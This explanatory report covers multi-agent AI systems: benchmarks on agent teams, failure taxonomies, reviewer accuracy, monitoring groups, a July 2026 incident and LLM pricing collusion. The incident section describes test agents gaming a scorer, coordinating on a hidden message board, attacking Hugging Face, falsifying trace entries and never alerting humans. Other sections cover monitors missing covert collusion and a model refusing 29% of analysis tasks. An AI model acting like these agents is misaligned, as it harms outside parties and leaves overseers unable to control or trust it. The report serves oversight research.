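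The extremes differ in how easily the work divides. In financial analysis, one subagent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The agents' messages used up the token budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and orchestrated teams took 27.7, so with equal budgets the teams had about a quarter as many tokens for each turn.

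Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Above that level there is less to improve, but coordination takes just as much work. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks added since the earlier version. But it is a loose rule. Teams of equals outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents were well above 45% there, and orchestrated teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents were well below 45%.

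The statistical support is also weaker than the study suggests. The term for this ceiling in its model has a p-value of 0.004 if every configuration counts as separate evidence, but 0.105 if results on the same benchmark count as related. The result that remains significant after both this adjustment and a correction for multiple comparisons is that success is higher where a single agent already does well, which could be true without any ceiling.

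Tests on three later models, all now superseded, gave the rule some support. On web searches, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and its best team improved on that by only 6.7%. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded 36% of the time alone, and its best team improved on that by 38.9%. If stronger models succeed alone more often, fewer tasks will be worth dividing among agents to improve accuracy.

### What "17.2 times" measures

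The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, teams of equals 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times, with a single agent counted as 1. These "trace-level" factors are estimates, based on the text of the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures create. The 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because single agents already failed more than half of theirs.

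A separate task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a factor of 1.18. Kim, Gu and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, so someone choosing between one agent and several should expect the number of failed tasks to differ by about that much, not seventeenfold.

The trace-level factor has other problems. It is supposed to measure the effects of coordination failures, but the study's own count of error types includes no such failures among independent agents, which do not communicate. It also does not significantly predict whether a system succeeds once other measures of coordination are taken into account.

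Under an orchestrator, errors from omitted context fell to 8.3%, from a baseline between 15.8% and 25.2%. Contradictions also became less common, but coordination failures appeared at a rate of 1.8%. That rate reached 12.4% in the hybrid system, which suggests that more channels between agents can create more problems than they prevent.

### How teams fail, and what newer models have changed

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the ways teams of agents go wrong. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. They developed it from 150 traces and then applied it to more than 1,600 from seven software frameworks.

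| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
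| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Only about a third of the failures were misalignment between agents. Many of the others, such as repeating steps or stopping too early, can happen to an agent working alone. With the same model, better organization raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another.

The models in that study are now old, and some of the failures it describes depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps require a shared process, so they do not occur when each agent keeps its own context. Agents with separate contexts have other failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability they need.

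Faulty checking has persisted in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three of them and found that incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of this gap is almost automatic, since an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has both checked incorrectly and failed.

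A more recent paper, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), tested ten coding models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. The model handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code the previous conversation had left. A chain therefore amounts to 20 agents working in sequence that share code but no memory.

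When given requests one at a time, the models completed 95% of them on average. If errors were independent, the models would complete 20 in a row without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95^20). They did so in 39% of chains. The final code passed every test in 51% of chains, because later work had repaired some mistakes. Although 39% is close to 36%, the errors were dependent. A request that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code.

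Newer models make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2% of the chains, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 66.7%. Handing over correct code did little harm, since models succeeded only about one percentage point less often on their own verified code than on code written by the project's developers. In this setting, where each request came with a detailed specification, the damage came from unnoticed mistakes rather than from the handovers themselves.

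### Can one agent check another?

A second agent could look for those unnoticed mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 pieces of finished work, half of them wrong. The models' verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. In the five-part example, a reviewer as lenient as those seven would leave the failure rate at 18% to 22%, little better than no check.

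These were hard cases because the agent that wrote the code had already submitted it as finished, usually after running its own tests. Clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognize, and Claude Code's auto mode blocked most of those in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer's detection rate on obvious errors is therefore a poor predictor of how many subtle ones it will catch.

An outside check worked better. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, and a repaired mistake no longer harmed later requests, but the repairs sometimes broke other things. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. The check relied on hidden tests that an ordinary owner would not have, but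 a user who tries a feature and reports what went wrong can provide a similar check. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending such reports directly to the subagent that did the work, instead of stopping at the orchestrator.

A checker on the same model as the maker can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that it can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts or look up evidence that the maker never sought. It may still miss an error if nothing prompts it to examine the claim. Presenting the work as someone else's also helps. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines how models acting as monitors go easy on their own output.

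Different models find partly different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that Claude model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. A weaker outside model was no better than the original. The study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

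### One agent or several?

Dividing work also allows separation of duties, an advantage that success rates don't measure. In a company, the employee who prepares a payment often cannot release it. Meta separates Muse from the Sentinel in a similar way. The customer support agent from the earlier example, which could leak a record by email, could become two agents, one that reads the records but has no email account and another that writes the emails but receives only an order number and a delivery date. Neither could leak the full record alone if software limited what they could pass to each other.

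The same boundary hides information that an agent may need. If the delivery is late because the customer is in hospital, the agent writing the email won't have that information and so won't adjust the tone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a more general argument based on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message can't contain more information about a task than the material its sender drew on, so passing work along can lose information but can't add any. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or outperformed teams when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning.

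Their argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the material it has. They expect teams to become competitive when it can't, for example because it has too much material to use well, or when the team can use more computing power. The argument also concerns what agents can infer from material they already have. A checker that runs a test or consults a new source adds information that wasn't in the maker's context.

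A single agent is easier to oversee in that it leaves one trace, where a reviewer can follow a decision from the instruction to the action. A team leaves several traces, with messages between them. But if the agent that did the work also judges it, the reviewer gets no second opinion, and a confident mistake looks much like a correct result.

When each step depends on the last, these results favor using one agent for the task and a separate check with its own permissions and tests. Dividing the task makes more sense when its parts are independent, as in the financial analysis, or when no single agent should hold all the permissions at once.

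## Can a group of agents be monitored one agent at a time?

Checking each agent separately can catch one that does something plainly wrong, but it can't show that several agents are acting together unless someone also compares their records. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company. Many of them stated in their own traces that this was outside their task, but no monitor was reading those traces. Investigators later needed six days and about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to work out who had done what.

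### What separate records leave out

Suppose a company has two purchasing agents, and each orders from supplier A half the time and supplier B the other half. They might choose independently or always choose the same supplier. Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases, so a monitor has to compare the two records to tell which is happening.

| Joint result | Independent choices | Choices that always match |
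|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 25% | 50% |
| Both choose B | 25% | 50% |
| One chooses each | 50% | 0% |

If the agents choose independently, the probability of 20 matches in a row is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A run like that is strong evidence of a connection, but the connection may be innocent. If supplier A is cheaper on half the days and both agents buy from whichever is cheaper, their orders will match every time without any communication between them. A monitor therefore needs the prices as well as the orders.

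The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. With that many pairs, a one-in-a-million coincidence is no longer surprising. If the 1,200 agents chose independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one pair matched on each of the first 20 orders. A monitor would have to wait for 27 straight matches to bring the chance of a false alarm below 1%.

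Even checking every pair of agents can miss a pattern. Suppose a third purchasing agent chooses A exactly when the first two disagree. Each agent still chooses A half the time, and any two of them look independent, but anyone who knows two of the choices can predict the third. Checking every group of three among 1,200 agents would mean checking about 287 million groups.

Watching something the agents share is more practical. If 1,200 agents choose independently, supplier A's share of the orders will be between 47% and 53% on nearly every day. If they all make the same choice, it will be either 0% or 100%, which is easy to notice. But 20 agents acting in step among 1,200 would barely change that share, so a small group could go unnoticed.

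*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods that regulators use against collusion between people. It proposes separate overseer agents that would look for suspiciously stable patterns in prices, bids or resource use, and would also read the monitored agents' messages, tool requests and changes to memory. An overseer that found something could slow the agents down, force them to randomize their choices or call a person. The classic use of such methods is against sellers that keep prices high together, but the methods apply equally to agents with one owner.

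Testing agents individually before they start work can also miss how they will behave in a group. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, placed a minority of agents that always argued for one decision into a larger population. Some alerts that an agent judged almost identically when alone led to sharply different decisions in the group. Letting the agents see one another's reasoning weakened the minority's influence but did not reliably stop it from taking over.

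The same experiments give some grounds for optimism. Magistrali and Shani could forecast how far a population would shift under attack by observing how it behaved without adversaries. When they removed or replaced the adversaries, average behavior moved back toward its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. An owner could therefore get some idea of how vulnerable a group is before an attack, but only by testing the agents together.

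### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reconstructs how the agents worked together. Both organizations study risks from AI.

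The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack.

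The messages had started two months earlier, when OpenAI was training the model that most of these agents later ran on.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking others for a missing file | No response |
| Around May 26 | They shared a way to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
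| June 27 | They probed OpenAI's internal network during a test | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Their heavy use brought down the shared service | Staff rebuilt it, which cleared the messages, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | They set up a new message board | No response |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16 |
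| July 19 | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 68 days after the first note, although an internal team had seen some of the activity after about two weeks. In June, responders traced an alert to agents that were using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that the board existed or how much the communication mattered.

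Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI rebuilt the service and believed this had fixed the problem. Staff had closed the route agents had used to gain administrator access, but the agents were still inclined to look for one another, and within two days they were communicating by a different method.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Each warning looked like a fault in one service or one test, and for such a fault it was reasonable to repair the service or leave the test running. Someone who had put together the May messages, the June alert and the July outage could have seen that agents were cooperating across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

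### How the agents organized themselves

The agent that set up the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it later coordinated hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

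One agent's trace would show the assignment it received but might not show which agent started the chain. Stopping the founder after the handover would not have ended its project, because its successor had the notes. Other agents took over as the main coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

Some of the agents' behavior makes sense only when the group is viewed as a whole. Coordinators asked agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues found that several agreed, some under pressure from other agents. In a list of test results, an agent that ran such an experiment and failed its task would look the same as any other agent that failed.

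Agents in the group overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

### Why agents joined, and why none raised the alarm

The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, and hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

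Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the hour when most agents did. They had AI analysts label the reasons each agent gave in its reasoning when it joined, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
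| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the numbers suggest that most agents joined for reasons related to their own test and only a minority were following a direct assignment. A monitor that searched for orders passed between agents would have missed many of the agents that joined.

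Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI describes another that paused because it had no authority to attack a real company. A different agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorization. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

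A few agents refused to join the attack, and others objected only to certain tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Agents could therefore stop one another from using a particular tactic while the attack continued.

None of the agents warned a human. A search of all the traces found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Some agents instead posted their concerns to the message board, which only the other agents read. An owner can't count on agents in a group to report each other, especially when they have no obvious way to reach a person.

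### What it took to reconstruct the incident

OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 80 traces and 150,000 entries from the message board. After two more visits, the investigators had about 1,300 traces and 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of some 5,900 files, which the agents had split to fit the board. A single trace often contained millions of tokens.

A large set of traces can still miss most of the relevant activity. During their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They took a random sample of messages and checked whether the set included the agents that wrote them. The results suggested that most of the agents involved in the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. When Wijk and colleagues repeated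 the test on the final set, they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

The missing traces had affected the investigators' conclusions. They first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of some large project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to the main coordinator.

They also had to estimate when each action happened, since actions in the traces had no timestamps. They used the moments when an agent had looked up the time as reference points and estimated the rest. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates in sparse stretches of the traces could be hours off. In an incident where agents copied one another within minutes, an error of an hour could reverse who appeared to have influenced whom.

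Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the traces, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

People could not have read this much material in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and Wijk and colleagues valued it at about $400,000, or roughly $300 per trace. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

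Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this analysis. The AI analysts made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of traces. They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label. Finally, the analysts might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the incident and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

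These doubts affect some findings more than others. The message count comes mostly from fixed search rules applied to the board, and people could check a sample. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on how an AI model interpreted their reasoning. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker still, because an analyst that missed deception, or chose to overlook it, would have reported the same thing.

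In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he did not know why leading AI companies weren't analyzing their agents' logs. OpenAI was already analyzing logs for most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. Monitoring every trace should also cost far less than $300 per trace, because a monitor looks for a few known signs, while investigators have to reconstruct a sequence of events.

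### How much the incident shows

The conditions were unusual. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. An ordinary company with five agents processing invoices has little reason to expect anything similar.

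OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, it found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. It also reports that the automated check it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

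These results come from the company whose safeguards failed to prevent the incident, and nobody outside it has confirmed them. Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not assess safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also had almost no data from before July 7, so the account of the early warnings relies on what OpenAI reported. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions.

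The incident is weaker evidence against monitoring agents separately than its size suggests. Unlike the purchasing agents in the earlier example, who each had a blameless record, many of the agents in the incident wrote in their own reasoning that they were attacking a company outside their task. A monitor that read one trace at a time could have caught them. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors for exactly these behaviors when it reviewed the incident, so this is a poor guide to how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

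A monitor that reads traces one at a time would still have had trouble showing how large the group was, who was directing it, or why some agents were ruining their own tests. Staff needed that information to decide how to respond. An alert about one agent might justify stopping that agent, but evidence that hundreds were sharing what they found would justify stopping the whole test.

### What OpenAI changed

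OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI also restricted its test environments' access to the internet and other internal systems. As of late August 2026, it had put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

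Agents would post about 200 messages in half an hour at the rate of the first three hours on the main board. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, which would bring the total to about 400. But the attack on Hugging Face began about two days after the board started, so a pause within an hour would probably have prevented it.

Most of these measures apply to agents one at a time, but two deal with groups. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs. It is also building a way to stop all runs of a given type at once, so staff don't have to find every participant first.

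OpenAI is also changing how it trains models so that agents distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, including other agents, and ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. During one of the training runs for the model involved in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply, so tracking only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

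### Can a monitor read a whole group?

AI models can be very good at finding suspicious messages when they have the complete conversation. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested two models on group conversations in which researchers had planted harmful messages. GPT-6 Astra identified all the planted messages and no others in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 it analyzed, but it refused to analyze the other 741 (29%).

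The two models were much worse at predicting whether an agent would act on the messages. Among the harmful conversations alone, their predictions were close to chance. A monitor like this could alert staff that a group is discussing something dangerous, but could not identify which members are about to act. It also needs the whole conversation, which nobody had assembled while the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

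Some groups may never discuss their plans where a monitor can read them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that debated for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to push through the worse option. In 57% of the attempts, none of these members argued for it publicly before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor of public positions caught only 5% of attempts with false alarms limited to 1%.

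Another approach is to use a probe, a small program that learns to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. Earlier studies had reported that probes detected secret collusion almost perfectly, but in those studies all of the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. One published probe could not distinguish the refusers from the colluders, and their version of another detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

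Mohsin and Rahman scored their own probes by how often each rated a randomly chosen colluder as more suspicious than a randomly chosen refuser, so guessing would score 0.5. Their best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from what the model could see, because it had mostly been detecting the instruction. A probe they trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude scored 0.73 without the instruction. It caught 45% of attempts when false alarms were limited to 1%.

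The difference matters because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A detector that looks for an instruction to collude might have found nothing until agents began giving one another orders. Probes did much better in a further test, scoring 0.995 when the collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt. But they require access to the model's internal activity, which a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't usually have.

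Owners can also reduce what they have to monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely to one another. This gives agents fewer ways to make secret agreements, but they could still signal through the timing of their actions or the files they produce, so the framework recommends monitoring those too. Structured handoffs also cover only the channels that the owner provides, and OpenAI had not provided any for these agents.

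Monitoring a group also requires knowing which agents to examine together. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 study by Makins and colleagues, who divided an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. At OpenAI, the agents on the board were working on many tasks in separate environments, so a monitor that grouped them by task would have put most of the collaborators in different groups. Grouping them by the internal services they used would have put them in the same group.

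## What changes when agents compete or have different owners?

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so investigators could eventually piece together most of the traces. When agents belong to different firms, nobody holds the whole record, and each firm may have good reasons to keep its part private. A company also wants its own agents to cooperate, but shoppers are better off if rival sellers' agents don't. In experiments, sellers' agents have often kept prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, although the size of the effect depends on the model, the number of sellers and how each firm sets up its agent.

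### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars make way for an ambulance in incompatible ways |
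| Conflict | Different, but with room for mutual gain | Yes | Fishing agents empty a lake they share |
| Collusion | Usually different, sometimes the same | No | Rival sellers' agents keep prices high |

Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome where an alternative would have made some agent better off and none worse off, even if no agent attacked another. They exclude cases where people want agents with completely opposed goals to cooperate, because one such agent can gain only what another loses.

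Agents can fail to coordinate even if each would pass a test alone. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

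Conflict can arise even when every agent does what its owner wants. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The user gains a little flexibility, but if every assistant did this, few people would get a table. In a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite, 15 language models managed shared fish stocks, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

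Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. But greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because agents would still have the incentives that lead to both and would act on them more skilfully.

The same behavior can be a success or a failure depending on who owns the agents. Two agents that settle on one price for the same product are doing their job if a single shop owns both, but may be colluding if rival shops own them. A monitor needs to know whom each agent works for. An automated check can also fail if it colludes with the agent it checks. Meta's Sentinel, for example, protects Muse's users only as long as it doesn't help Muse get around the limits set on it.

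### Keeping prices high without a message

Suppose two sellers' agents each set a price once a day. Each earns 5 a day if both charge the competitive price and 9 if both charge a higher one. An agent that undercuts the higher price earns 12 that day, but its rival charges the competitive price from the next day on, and both then earn 5 a day.

Let δ be the value today of earning 1 tomorrow. Earning 1 the day after is then worth δ², and so on. The two choices are worth:

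- Keeping the high price: 9 + 9δ + 9δ² + … = 9/(1 − δ)
- Undercutting: 12 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the high price pays if 9/(1 − δ) is at least 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives:

9 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 5δ = 12 − 7δ

so δ ≥ 3/7

A seller who undercuts gains 3 once and loses 4 on every later day. The seller does better not to undercut if tomorrow counts for at least 3/7 (about 43%) as much as today. A shop that changes its prices daily and expects to stay in business easily meets this condition, because tomorrow counts almost as much as today.

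*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general threshold for δ as the one-day gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit. More rivals raise the threshold, because an undercutter can take customers from all of them. If undercutting earned 21 instead of 12, δ would have to be at least 12/16, or 3/4. Poor information also raises the threshold. If the rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes 3/(3 + 4ρ), which is 3/5 when the rival notices half the time.

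To keep charging a high price, the agents need only see each other's prices and expect a response. They don't need to send messages, so reading their messages would reveal nothing. But the calculation shows only that a high price can last once both agents charge it. Two agents that always charge the competitive price also have no reason to change, so it takes experiments to find out which outcome real agents reach.

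### What pricing agents have done in experiments

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first well-known test of collusion between language models. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention that the rival was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through prices.

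The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged $1.92. When the prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, the agents charged $1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. When the prompt only had a reminder that profit was important, they charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price. Also telling them that earlier profits were preferable to later ones made almost no difference. This doesn't clearly contradict theory, since the prompt didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a mild preference leaves the discount factor δ high.

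To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own notes mentioned a price war, so a monitor reading the notes would have little to find. Wanting to avoid a price war is also ordinary business caution. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring agents' reasoning cannot detect this kind of collusion.

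Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average, so the effect remained after two years of progress. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used the same market in a small pilot with the newer GPT-6-Luna. Prices settled around the monopoly level in three of five markets and stayed above it in the other two.

Keppo and colleagues doubt that such prices would last in real markets, where sellers differ and there are often more than two. They ran ten simulations of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition, mostly with a small open model from DeepSeek. They report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

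However, they measured all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, and the paper's demand formula gives the right one for each market.

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price for that number | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
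| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The five-seller price is also the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the other sellers charged at least as much. Adding sellers beyond three weakens the effect, but with five sellers, prices were still above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues say collusion failed with five sellers because the sellers' prices never stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds. That criterion tests whether sellers agree on a price, but buyers can overpay even when sellers don't agree.

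Their other results show which differences between two sellers matter. The figures below use the two-seller benchmark, which is correct here.

| Two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both value future profit | 22% |
| One values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One uses Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method | 2% to 8% |
| One uses a smaller model | 21% |

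The benefits of unequal information may not carry over to better models. In five simulations per condition with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, and hiding one agent's price history from the other still left them 42% above it. The patient pair's price of $2.31 was higher than a monopolist would charge, so the sellers lost profit too. High prices therefore don't prove that agents have worked out a clever joint strategy.

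A plain instruction not to collude brought GPT-5-mini's price down to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1.00. This left the sellers with almost no profit, so few firms would choose to use the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could verify that a firm was using it.

*Faithful yet Collusive* compared eight models in markets with two and three sellers. All three frontier models charged more than the competitive price in both, though by a smaller margin with three sellers, while several open-source models tended to undercut one another destructively. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with automatically improved prompts kept prices high more steadily than agents with ordinary prompts, including in markets they had not seen before.

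The information a pricing agent receives and the way it sets prices can matter as much as its prompt. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

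Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and the prompt isn't enough. They avoid calling the result collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning. Most conventional pricing algorithms did become competitive in the study's market. Among the 21 pairings that didn't include one exceptional algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds.

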